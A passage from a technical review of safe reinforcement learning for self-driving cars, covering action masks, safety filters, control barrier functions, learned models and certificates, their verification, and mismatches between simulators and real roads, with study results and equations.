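Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, used masking for a left turn at a junction without signals. The car meets another car and a pedestrian, and can brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. Before training, a computer works out how safe each action is in each state. Let $P(s,a)$ be the highest probability of completing the turn without a collision if the car takes action $a$ now and the safest actions afterwards. It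 satisfies

$$P(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'}P(s',a')$$

with a value of 1 once the car has completed the turn and 0 after a collision. This calculation is a form of *model checking*, in which a computer tests a formal requirement against a model of the system. The mask allows only actions for which $P(s,a)$ is above 0.9999. If no action qualifies, the car takes the safest one available.

Bouton and colleagues simulated 10,000 turns with each policy:

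| Policy | Turns with a collision | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0% | 87.3 |
| Hand-written rule | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Learned with a crash penalty | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Learned with the mask | 0% | 28.5 |

Adjusting the crash penalty did not work as well as the mask. The penalty that gave 0.96% was 1.5 times the reward for completing the turn. When the penalty was 5 times the reward, the car never left its starting position. With the mask, the reward only has to encourage the car to finish quickly.

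Ten thousand turns without a collision are not enough to confirm the 0.9999 bound, though. A policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on each turn would pass this test 37% of the time. The bound for each choice also assumes that the car takes the safest actions from then on, but the policy may take another slightly risky action at the next step. In the worst case, these risks could add up to about 0.28% over a turn of 28 steps. The real risk seems to have been far lower, since the random policy made about 87 permitted choices per turn and never crashed.

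The masked policy took 28% longer than the unmasked one, and part of the delay may come from using separate masks for the other car and the pedestrian. Bouton and colleagues computed them separately because a table covering both road users would have needed about 23 million states, compared with about 190,000 in total for the two masks. They allowed only actions that passed both. Separate masks can't account for the other car stopping for the pedestrian, which might give the automated car time to turn. When only a pedestrian was present, the masked policy was faster than the unmasked one, at 17.2 steps against 22.7.

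### Filters on recorded motorways

Motorway traffic has too many possible situations for a table, so in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff compute the mask while the car drives. The policy can change lane to the left, change to the right or stay in its lane. For each manoeuvre, a planner generates paths of up to 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end. The filter checks that these paths avoid everywhere other vehicles could reach. If no manoeuvre passes, a verified cruise control takes over and keeps a safe distance.

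They trained and tested the policy on the German motorway recordings described earlier. The car had to reach the final position of the vehicle it replaced. Filtered policies caused no collisions during training or testing, while unfiltered ones caused collisions in 0.8% to 1.3% of tests. The tests excluded collisions the car did not cause, such as a recorded vehicle hitting it from behind.

Checking every manoeuvre made each training step about 49 times slower. The filtered policies needed only a third as many steps, so training took about 16 times as long overall. Krasowski and colleagues also added the filter to policies that had been trained without it. These policies caused no collisions and reached 87% of their goals, as many as the best policy trained with the filter. Adding the filter after training can therefore save a great deal of computing time in a simulator, where crashes are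 harmless, but a car that learns on real roads needs the filter during training.

Wang and Althoff extended the approach from a few manoeuvres to continuous control. Their policy outputs a series of steering and acceleration commands, and the filter projects these commands to the nearest plan that passes their online verification. The filtered car never caused a collision or left the road during training, while an unfiltered car crashed or left the road in almost every attempt during the first third of training. The filtered car also learned much faster.

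The filter alone does not get the car to its destination. In the random-action test described earlier, the car reached its goal in only 24% of scenes and ran out of time in 47%. Wang and Althoff excluded from training the scenes in which the filter had found no safe speed plan at the start, so their comparison of learning speeds does not cover the traffic in which the filter is most restrictive.

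### Taking the filter away

A policy trained with a safety filter may never learn to drive safely without it. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, tested this with a filter that projects steering and acceleration onto a set of barrier conditions. One policy trained with the filter alone, and another also received a penalty for each correction. The penalty was 50 for a correction as large as the maximum acceleration, compared with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal. Wang tested the policies on recorded motorway traffic and in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the car.

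| Training | Test traffic | Goals reached with filter | Collisions without filter | Goals reached without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Recorded | – | 3.1% | 83.4% |
| Filter | Recorded | 93.2% | 29.3% | 47.7% |
| Filter and penalty | Recorded | 88.1% | 4.3% | 90.0% |
| No filter | SUMO | – | 0.9% | 88.0% |
| Filter | SUMO | 68.8% | 4.5% | 35.3% |
| Filter and penalty | SUMO | 82.4% | 0.8% | 81.8% |

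With the filter on, no policy had an accident. Without it, the policy trained with the filter alone collided in 29.3% of the recorded scenes, far more often than the policy trained without a filter. In SUMO, it also left the road in 34% of tests. The penalty removed most of this dependence on the filter. In the lane-changing study, Krasowski and colleagues also found that policies collided in 23% to 27% of tests after they removed the filter. They explain that these policies had never experienced dangerous situations and so had not learned to handle them.

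In both motorway studies, the policies trained without a filter had crashed in simulation and learned from it, and they were much safer on their own than the policies trained with a filter and no penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, however, warns that if the filter is present only in deployment, "the policy may never internalize safety".

A policy's dependence on its filter does no harm while the filter works and its model is right. When the sensors miss someone or a driver does something outside the model, the policy's learned behavior is the only protection left. Wang's filter, for example, was based on the assumptions that the car could react instantly and that all vehicles could brake equally hard, so its clean record applies to a simulation that shares those assumptions.

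### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

Researchers have often assumed that a filter limits how well a policy can eventually perform. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that this need not be true. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the actions that are certain to keep the car inside it. A *perfect filter* $\phi$ turns each proposal $a$ into an executed action that satisfies two conditions:

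$$\phi(s,a)\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ if } a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The filter blocks every unsafe action and allows every safe one. According to the theorem, learning with such a filter is always safe, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one. The theorem also implies that a policy close to the best in the filtered environment is equally close to the best safe policy in the real environment, as long as the filter stays in place.

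The first claim follows from the definition, because a car that starts in the safe set can never leave it. The second holds because the filtered world is itself an ordinary learning problem. For the third, let $V$ be the value of future states. The best result available at each step satisfies

$$\max_{a}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}=\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}$$

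where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. On the left, the learner can propose anything, but the filter's output is always a safe action, and every safe action is available by proposing it. Both sides therefore choose from the same options. Since this is true at every step, the best long-run value is also the same.

In the merging example, suppose carrying on is worth 6 and slowing down is worth 4. If the filter replaces the two unsafe actions with slowing down, those proposals are also worth 4, and carrying on is still the best proposal at 6. The theorem holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. But if an over-cautious filter also rejects carrying on, every proposal leads to slowing down and the best value drops to 4.

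The theorem requires that training starts inside the safe set and that the filter, the rewards and the behaviour of traffic stay fixed. Self-play breaks the last condition, because the other drivers change as the policy learns. The theorem also concerns the best achievable long-run result, not how quickly a learner reaches it. A neural network can still stall through action aliasing, as four of the ten runs mentioned earlier did, even though a good policy exists. The theorem also does not compare the filtered policy with an unsafe one, which might merge faster by taking gaps that are sometimes too small.

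Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. A small two-wheeled robot had to either reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a square wall. They couldn't compute a perfect filter because the robot has at least 40 observed variables, so they trained a fallback policy and tried two ways of deciding when to use it. One filter simulates the proposed action and then up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the robot comes to a safe stop. The other evaluates a learned estimate of the safety value function at the current state.

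Over five training runs on each task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The estimating filter allowed some, but fewer than unfiltered standard learning or constrained policy optimisation. Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the final reward of the others. On the circling task, the simulating filter led to a clearly higher reward, probably because the robot spent less of its training hitting the wall.

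These results are good evidence that an imperfect filter can be good enough, at least when obstacles stand still and stopping is always safe. The simulating filter could also predict the robot's future using the same simulator the robot was running in. A car on a motorway is surrounded by moving traffic, can't safely stop in many places, and has no exact simulator of what other drivers will do.

### What cautious filters cost

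Real filters reject many safe actions. In the lane-changing study, filtered policies reached 75% to 88% of their goals, compared with 95% to 97% for unfiltered ones. Krasowski and colleagues write that the filtered car was more cautious than normal drivers in dense traffic, because the predicted regions left it little free space. In Wang's SUMO tests, adding the filter reduced the share of goals reached from 88.0% to 68.8%.

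Part of that loss came from how the policy had learned, not from the filter's caution. In SUMO, the penalty raised the share to 82.4% with the same filter, so learning accounted for about 14 of the 19 percentage points lost. Training with the filter also weakened the worst lane-changing policy, which reached 75% of its goals. A policy with the same type of network reached 87% when it trained without the filter and had it added afterwards. The filters themselves therefore lowered these results by at most about 6 percentage points in SUMO and 10 in the lane-changing tests, and a better policy might have lost less.

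Some of the remaining loss may come from the safety requirement itself. In the lane-changing study, the goals came from human drivers who did not always keep the safe distance, and the unfiltered policies violated it even more. A car that always keeps the distance may be unable to reach some of those goals in time, even with a perfect filter.

Filtering can also improve performance. On recorded traffic, Wang's filtered policy reached 93.2% of its goals, compared with 83.4% for the unfiltered one. Wang suggests that learning was easier because the policy no longer had to work out how to avoid collisions. But recorded vehicles do not react to the car, and the advantage disappeared in SUMO, where other vehicles do. The filter's caution seems to reduce performance more when drivers respond to each other.

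### Using the barrier condition as a lesson

A barrier condition can also train a policy without ever overruling it. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, did this for connected vehicles at a junction with several lanes in each direction. They argue that filtering becomes hard to compute when many vehicles constrain each other at once. Their training program instead inserts the vehicles' chosen actions into the barrier condition and measures by how much they satisfy it. If this amount, $\psi$, is negative, the actions violate the condition and the vehicle receives a penalty:

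$$\rho(\psi)=-\min\Big\{\max\Big\{-\frac{\psi}{\psi_{\text{th}}},\,0\Big\},\,1\Big\}$$

The threshold $\psi_{\text{th}}$ sets how large a violation has to be for the full penalty of 1. The final reward averages the penalties for the two road edges and for other vehicles, and adds a reward for moving forward.

This signal is more immediate than a penalty for being too close. In the earlier example, the car is driving at 25 m/s, 40 metres behind another doing 20 m/s. If the following car accelerates at 1 m/s², $\psi$ is −5.25, and if it brakes at 1 m/s², $\psi$ is −2.25. With a threshold of 10, the penalties are about 0.53 and 0.23, so the learner immediately gets feedback that braking was better. The distance and time-to-collision at that moment are the same for both actions, so penalties based on them can distinguish the two only later.

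Xu and Alrifaee compared the barrier reward with a distance penalty and a time-to-collision penalty. Each policy drove for 60 seconds, scoring 1 for every vehicle that crossed the junction and −1 for every collision, with a deduction for uncomfortable driving. Averaged over all the settings they tried, the barrier reward scored 7.2, time-to-collision −2.3 and distance −2.8. These averages depend on which settings they chose to test, and the other methods each had two safety settings to tune, while the barrier reward had one. With the best settings, the scores were much closer, at 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5 respectively, so the barrier reward's clearest advantage is that it needs less tuning.

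The score also doesn't show how safe the policies were, because nine crossings without a collision and 19 crossings with ten collisions both score 9 if comfort is ignored. The simulated vehicles were the size of model cars, had a top speed of 1 m/s, and received each other's positions by radio.

During the tests, Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how much a filter would have corrected each policy's actions, but did not apply the corrections. On their measure, the best barrier-trained policy would have needed a correction of 1.3%, compared with 1.9% for time-to-collision and 10.0% for distance. A filter would therefore rarely have to change such a policy's actions much, but without one the vehicles have no guarantee against a collision.

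## Learning the model or the safety certificate from data

The filters described so far rely on a model and a safety check that engineers wrote before training. Both are hard to write for a real car. Braking depends on the tyres, the load and the road surface, and there is still no general method for designing barrier functions that respect the limits of the brakes. Another family of hybrids keeps the form of a model-based guarantee but uses data to learn the model of the car's motion or the function that certifies its safety.

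In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) use the example of a car approaching a pedestrian to explain why a learned model is useful. The car has not hit anyone yet, but it is so close and moving so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. They call such a state *irrecoverable*. A car with a good model can identify where these states begin without hitting anyone, by predicting far enough ahead to cover the time it needs to stop.

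Looking ahead also removes the need for an enormous crash penalty. Suppose that every irrecoverable state leads to a crash within $H$ steps, that the reward per step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that a crashed car receives $-C$ at every step from then on. Safe actions then always score higher than unsafe ones if

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=10$, the penalty $C$ only has to exceed 0.11. It can be this small because the motion here is deterministic, so an unsafe action always leads to a crash. In the 2016 argument, the penalty had to exceed a billion because reckless driving rarely ended in one.

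The result depends on an accurate model, and learned models contain errors. Thomas and colleagues therefore prove safety for a *calibrated* model, which predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. The proof does not cover the version they tested on simulated walking and running robots, which averaged over several learned models because assuming the worst case made the robots too cautious to explore.

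### Planning for every plausible model

Suppose the car's next state is $f(s,a)$ plus random noise, where $f$ is unknown. After $n$ episodes, the learner has a best estimate $\mu_n$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$, which is large where there are few data. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts from nearby measurements, supplies both. Larger systems use an *ensemble* of neural networks trained on the same data and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. The plausible models are

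$$\mathcal F_n=\{f:\ |f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{for every } s \text{ and } a\}$$

where $\beta_n$ sets how wide the error bars are. The learner may use a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit $d$ under all of these models:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F_n}J_C(\pi,f)\le d$$

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at 20 m/s, and its maximum braking rate could be anything from 4 to 9 m/s². At first, it may use only policies that start braking at least 50 metres away, the stopping distance at 4 m/s². It brakes as hard as it can and measures 7 m/s², give or take 0.5. The training program refits the model, which raises the lowest plausible braking rate to 6.5 m/s². A policy that starts braking 31 metres away, forbidden one episode earlier, is now safe under every plausible model. Further measurements bring the limit closer to the true stopping distance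 of about 29 metres.

A car that always brakes gently for its passengers' comfort would never learn how hard it can brake, so it would always need 50 metres. A safe learner therefore has to try informative actions as well as ones that earn a high reward.

Overlapping teams at ETH Zurich have turned this cycle into three algorithms. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, separate exploration from the task. For a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm picks the permitted policy whose outcome is most uncertain, and only then starts to maximise the reward. In the theoretical version, a new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

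$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d$$

where $P_n$ is the highest expected cost under any plausible model and $D$ bounds the extra cost that could result from acting differently. The set therefore grows outwards from the safe start, one neighbouring policy at a time. If only unsafe policies connect the best policy to the starting set, the algorithm may never reach it.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a conservative policy that comes from a simulator or recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, tries a new policy but keeps a running total of the cost so far, $c_{<t}$. It carries out the proposed action $a_t$ only if

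$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where $Q_c$ is a cautious estimate of the cost of taking this action and then handing over to the conservative policy. If the limit is 1 and the car has already used 0.3, for example, it may take an action with an estimated further cost of 0.5 but not one with 0.8 (ignoring the discount). Otherwise, the conservative policy takes over.

The new policy trains inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. Each practice run ends when the conservative policy would have taken over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the conservative policy would have earned from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a handover whenever it can safely earn more. Handovers become rarer as the model improves.

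SOOPER avoids the intractable search for the worst plausible model by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the cost. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such penalties often cause too much caution. Their algorithm draws $M$ random models, trims them to fit the data, and requires the policy to meet a slightly stricter limit in each of them:

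$$J_C(\pi,f_m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for } m=1,\ldots,M$$

The margin $\Delta$ covers the difference between the true motion and the closest sampled model. The algorithm explores by requiring each policy to visit enough uncertain situations, rather than in a separate phase, and it stops exploring when no safe policy can meet this requirement.

The proof requires enough samples that at least one is almost certain to be close to the truth everywhere. Suppose the state has four variables, and a random sample has a 5% chance of being close enough in each one if the initial estimate is exactly right. If the true motion may differ from that estimate by a moderate amount (a bound of 2 in the paper's units), 95% confidence requires about 1.4 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer were enough in practice, but the theorem does not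 apply with fewer samples.

### From pendulums to model race cars

All three papers report very few violations during learning:

| Study | System | Breaches of the cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Simulated pendulum and cart with a pole | None, and no cost at all |
| As and colleagues | Simulated robots with cameras | Some, but fewer than other methods |
| Wendl and colleagues | Five simulated tasks with altered dynamics | None |
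| Wendl and colleagues | Real model race car, five runs | None |
| Vignola and colleagues | Simulated pendulum and cart with a pole | None |
| Vignola and colleagues | Real model race car, three runs | None |

When As and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues ignored uncertainty and planned with only the average model, the learner broke the safety limits. Allowing for uncertainty lowered the final reward in the earlier study. The camera-based robots had a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which they could be unsafe without penalty. As and colleagues compare this to collecting data under supervision, but a car that needs such a period has not learned safely from the start.

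The race car is the closest of these tests to driving. The remote-controlled car receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind tyres, despite delays in its controls and position measurements. Wendl and colleagues started with a policy trained in a physics-based simulator, and learning on the real car roughly doubled its reward. Vignola and colleagues started with recordings of the real car and also improved on the initial policy. In their experiment, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so the car could touch one and still stay within a limit above zero.

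The guarantee in all three papers is that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of a training run. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both leave limits on individual states to future work. Their methods also assume a reset after each episode. A researcher can reset a model car by carrying it back to the start, but a car on a motorway has to continue from wherever its last action left it.

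### Training a policy with a barrier

A hybrid can also use data to help satisfy or construct a safety certificate. An early driving study went only part of the way. In 2021, Ma, Chen and colleagues, in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, kept a hand-written barrier function and trained the policy to satisfy it. Their function $h$ measures how far the car is from breaking a required distance. Written so that safe values are positive, as before, the condition is

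$$h(s_{t+m})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)^m\,h(s_t)$$

An ordinary barrier condition compares the safety margin at one time step with the margin at the next, but a steering or braking command may take several steps to change the car's position. The generalised condition therefore compares the present margin with the margin $m$ steps later. With the paper's basic settings of $m=3$ and $\alpha=0.3$, the margin may shrink to as little as 34% of its present value over three steps. The training program predicts those steps with a vehicle model, then updates the policy much as constrained policy optimisation (CPO) does.

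Ma and colleagues tested the method at a simulated six-lane junction with up to eight relevant vehicles. They measured violations by how far the car intruded into the required distances. CPO scored 0.646, a model-based method that looked ten steps ahead scored 0.493, and the barrier method scored 0.374. A version that adjusted $\alpha$ automatically reduced violations to 0.169 but had the lowest driving score. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to approximations in the policy update. The other vehicles were unusually easy to predict because the simulator provided information about whether each one was about to turn.

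### Learning a barrier from an opponent

More recent methods learn the barrier as well. In their 2026 paper on robust barrier functions, Oh and colleagues approximate the value function of the safety game, which is impossible to calculate on a grid for a system with many variables, by training neural networks to play the game. A controller chooses the action $u$, an opponent sees it and chooses a disturbance $d$, and a critic, $Q(x,u,d)$, estimates the smallest safety margin that will follow. After each simulated step to a new state $x'$, the training program moves $Q(x,u,d)$ towards

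$$(1-\gamma)\,g(x')+\gamma\min\{g(x'),\,Q(x',u',d')\}$$

where $g$ is the current margin and $u'$ and $d'$ are the players' next choices. If the margin is now 5 metres but the critic expects it to fall to 2, the target with $\gamma=0.99$ is 2.03 metres. The controller learns to raise the critic's estimate and the opponent learns to lower it. The opponent learns faster so that it can keep up with changes in the controller.

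Oh and colleagues then train a new opponent against many different controllers, since the finished filter may choose actions that the original controller never would. In operation, the filter looks for the action closest to the one the policy proposed that also satisfies

$$Q\big(x,u,\hat d(x,u)\big)\ \ge\ \beta\big(V(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat d$ is the new opponent's reply, $V$ is the value of the current state, and $\beta$ sets how much of the margin must remain after one step. The filter needs only a simulator to train in, not equations of motion.

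For a pendulum, whose true safe set can be computed exactly, the learned safe set was nearly as large as the true one. A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, which an opponent pushed with a force of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the learned barrier, compared with 38% of trials with a filter that switched to a fallback at the last moment and 16% with no filter. Oh and colleagues explain that waiting until the last moment makes the filter more sensitive to errors in the learned value. This is a good reason to intervene early when the safety boundary is an estimate.

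A filter that considers only collisions can still leave a car stuck. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) addresses this with two learned value functions. One estimates whether the car can safely reach a goal, and the other whether it can stay there safely. In 1,000 simulated races between small F1TENTH cars, the goal was to overtake and stay ahead. With this filter, the car completed 98.0% of races without a collision and averaged 9.6 successful overtakes per race. With a filter that only avoided collisions, it completed 98.2% without a collision but made only one overtake per race.

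Even so, about 20 races included a collision. With exact value functions, the theorem would rule out collisions from almost every position where the car could safely get ahead and stay there, but Oh and colleagues state that the guarantees "do not automatically extend to learned values and policies".

### Checking a learned certificate

A barrier network is a candidate until someone shows that it satisfies the barrier condition at every relevant state. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, set out what the proof has to cover. For equations of motion $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$ and a barrier network $B$, two statements must hold:

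$$B(x)<0\ \text{ at every unsafe } x$$

$$\nabla B(x)f(x)+\max_{u}\nabla B(x)g(x)u+\alpha B(x)\ge0\ \text{ wherever } B(x)\ge0$$

The second is that at least one available action meets the barrier condition. Checking a million random states is not enough, because a violation could lie between them.

One approach is to give the negation of these statements to a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, a program that searches for a case that makes a formula true. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the barrier is valid. Otherwise, it may find a counterexample to use in further training. For the hand-written barrier $h=D-1.5v$ and brakes limited to 8 m/s², it could return the earlier case of a car at 30 m/s, 45 metres behind a stationary vehicle, where the condition requires braking at 20 m/s².

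SMT solvers become very slow as the network or the number of state variables grows. Vertovec and colleagues instead divide the state space into small regions and calculate bounds for each one. For the same hand-written barrier with $\alpha=0.5$, the left side of the condition under full braking equals 12 minus the closing speed plus $0.5h$. In a region where the closing speed is 10 to 11 m/s and $h$ is 2 to 3 metres, this is at least $12-11+1=2$, so one calculation confirms the condition for every state in the region. If a bound is too loose to decide, the program divides the region further. The method can fail to confirm a valid barrier, but it never approves an invalid one. It handles larger networks than SMT-based methods, although adding state variables still greatly increases the number of regions.

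Other methods avoid some of this work. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into training, so no separate verification is necessary. Its test systems are small, however. One has four state variables, and on another, the simplest network was still unverified after 10,000 rounds of training. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses barriers that consistently rise or fall with each variable. The worst state in a box is then always at a known corner, so checking finitely many points is enough. This might suit car-following better than steering, because a larger gap is always safer, while steering left is safer in some situations and more dangerous in others.

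If the checker is sound, it doesn't matter where the certificate came from. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model writes certificates for small mathematical systems, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them. But verification only checks the certificate against the equations, so a car with a verified barrier can still crash on an icy road if the equations don't account for the ice.

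When no complete proof is possible, a statistical test can give a weaker guarantee. Oh and colleagues suggest *conformal prediction*, which uses random trials to bound how often a learned certificate is wrong. In the simplest case, if $N$ random trials all stay safe, the failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. The robot's 50 safe trials show only that its failure rate is below about 6%, and showing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion safe trials. The bound applies only to situations drawn the same way as those tested, so rare events are again a problem.

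A car can also keep testing its certificate while it drives. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) studies this for systems with random disturbances. In its convention, the barrier's expected value must not rise from one step to the next. One learned barrier in the paper fails this test at a specific state, which is enough to reject it. Another experiment introduces noise after 100 steps. Such monitoring is useful for a car whose tyres and surroundings change, but by the time the evidence is clear, the car may already be unable to recover.

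### What the data cannot supply

Vignola and colleagues write that guaranteeing safety during exploration is "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge. Their proof assumes that the true motion is smooth to a known degree, that the error bars contain it, and that at least one policy is safe under every model considered plausible at the start.

A smoothness assumption extends what the car learned in one situation to similar ones. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which means that if two situations differ by $r$, their outcomes differ by at most $Lr$. With $L=2$, a recorded step that ended 3 metres inside the safe region shows that all starting points within 1.5 metres were safe too. The paper justifies this assumption on the grounds that there are many ways to estimate $L$ from data. But the steepest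 change in the data gives only a lower limit on $L$, since a steeper change could lie between two samples.

Road grip can change abruptly. A car that has measured a braking deceleration of 7 m/s² on dry asphalt may get only 1.5 m/s² on a patch of ice a metre further on, which raises its stopping distance from 29 to 133 metres. Learned certificates can also change abruptly. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that learned safety margins can jump almost discontinuously at the edge of the failure set, and proves that the bound on the value function's steepness grows in proportion to the bound on the margin's steepness. Near such a jump, a small measurement error can change the classification from safe to unsafe.

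The ice also breaks the assumption about error bars. If an ensemble has trained only on dry roads and its inputs do not reveal the ice, its networks will make similar wrong predictions, and the error bars will be too narrow. Error bars from Gaussian processes are provably wide enough, given a known bound on how complicated the motion can be. The real race cars used ensembles, which have no such proof, so their clean records are encouraging experimental results but do not demonstrate the theorem.

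SOOPER's proof requires the conservative starting policy to be at least as safe as the best policy from *every* state, including states it would never enter by itself. This is demanding, because a policy trained on gentle driving might have to take over in the middle of a fast swerve. If the policy comes from a simulator, the proof also needs a known limit on how far the simulator's predictions differ from the real car's motion. Choosing that limit is much like choosing the maximum braking rate in an RSS formula.

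### Learning safety from careful drivers

Learning a safety certificate from recordings of careful human driving requires no crashes, but the recordings do not show where danger begins. If every recorded driver stays at least a second behind the car ahead, the recordings would look the same whether a half-second gap is dangerous or merely uncomfortable. Drivers also avoid pavements as consistently as they avoid walls, so the recordings do not show that mounting an empty pavement is sometimes the best way to avoid a crash.

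A learner can treat everything outside the recordings as unsafe, but this may forbid many harmless actions. It can instead assume what the drivers were trying to do and infer the constraint they were obeying, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) does. If a driver in a hurry repeatedly avoids a shortcut, the method can infer that the shortcut is probably forbidden. This works only if the learner knows what the driver wanted and the driver pursued it competently. If the driver was also avoiding potholes, the method would wrongly infer that the shortcut was forbidden.

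Recordings can also make dangerous driving look safe. A driver who follows half a second behind another car for an hour without incident provides thousands of examples labelled "safe", but none of them shows what would have happened if the car ahead had braked hard. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) reduces the need for labels by also using unlabelled demonstrations. But extra recordings can't show what the other driver might have done unless the learner adds a model of possible braking. The paper leaves systems that use lidar or camera images to future work.

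### How close these methods are to the road

Ma and colleagues tested their policy on a full-size car, a Chang'an CS55. It drove through a two-lane junction in nine situations, three for each direction of travel, and slowed down, stopped, sped up or steered around virtual vehicles as needed. A computer placed these vehicles in a digital copy of the junction and sent their positions to the car, so the test included real steering and braking but no real drivers or detection errors. The policy had finished training before the test, and its barrier function was hand-written.

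Other real-world tests used a model race car among stationary tyres and a four-legged robot, which jumped a 25-centimetre gap with the September 2026 filter. These tests show that learned models and certificates can work on machines with delays and imperfect motion. They do not cover the hardest part of driving, which is dealing with road users who have their own intentions and respond to the car. Li and colleagues suggest their merging method for training on real roads, but they tested it only in simulation, with a hand-built model of how the other vehicles would move.

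## Whether simulators and safety models match real roads

A safety model such as RSS needs only limits on how traffic behaves, for example that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². A simulator also has to reproduce how often people brake that hard, how they respond to the automated car and, if the policy uses cameras, what the street looks like. Limits are easier to get right because real traffic only has to stay within them, but if traffic exceeds one, the safety proof no longer applies.

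*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. If it is easier than the road, it gives *false confidence*, because the system passes its tests and then fails in traffic. If it is harder than the road or faulty, it causes *false alarms*, failures that would not happen on the road. Safety models can go wrong in the same two ways. A limit that is too narrow gives false confidence, and one that is too wide makes the car brake unnecessarily.

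Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Only 61 reported measures from more than one of four categories, which were sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Most of the studies therefore can't show whether a given mismatch, such as unrealistic images, changes the number of collisions.

### Pedestrians the car has not detected

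A proof of safe distances covers only the road users that the car has detected. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, RSS and set-based prediction both calculate safe distances as if the pedestrian were not there. Neither calculation reveals the mistake, so the safety filter lets the car continue. *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, lists this among the main limitations of RSS.

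*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes PURSS, an extension of RSS that accounts for some of this uncertainty. RSS can list the safe actions for any description of the scene. Suppose the car is 99% confident that the object ahead is either a cyclist or a motorcyclist. If it takes only actions that are safe in both cases, its action is safe with at least 99% probability. This turns worst-case safety into a chance constraint, whose reliability depends on how accurate the confidence figure is.

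The review also covers *incurred severity*, which measures how much worse the possible consequences become when a car acts on an imperfect view of the scene. The case study for this measure covered road users that the system had misclassified. It left road users that the system misses altogether, which are more dangerous, to later work.

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image is more likely to miss them in the next, because a cause such as dark clothing is still there a tenth of a second later. Repeated images therefore reduce the risk less than they would if misses were independent. With independent misses, a detector that missed a pedestrian in 10% of images would miss ten in a row only once in ten billion times. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) derives safety bounds for robots that allow for failed detections, and treats this correlation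 as the key technical difficulty. To keep the bounds practical, it filters out the most extreme cases before adding a margin. That may be reasonable for a slow robot, but it is harder to justify for a car, because the extreme cases are the ones in which people are killed.

Many simulators avoid the problem by giving the policy exact positions. Others rebuild real streets from recordings and render what the cameras would see as the car moves. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two published driving networks, UniAD and VAD, detect objects in such renderings. It compared its own simulator, also called AETHER, with others on 17 scenes. These included HUGSIM, the simulator in which researchers tested the self-play student described earlier. The table gives detection accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, first from the real car's recording position and then from 3 metres to the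 side.

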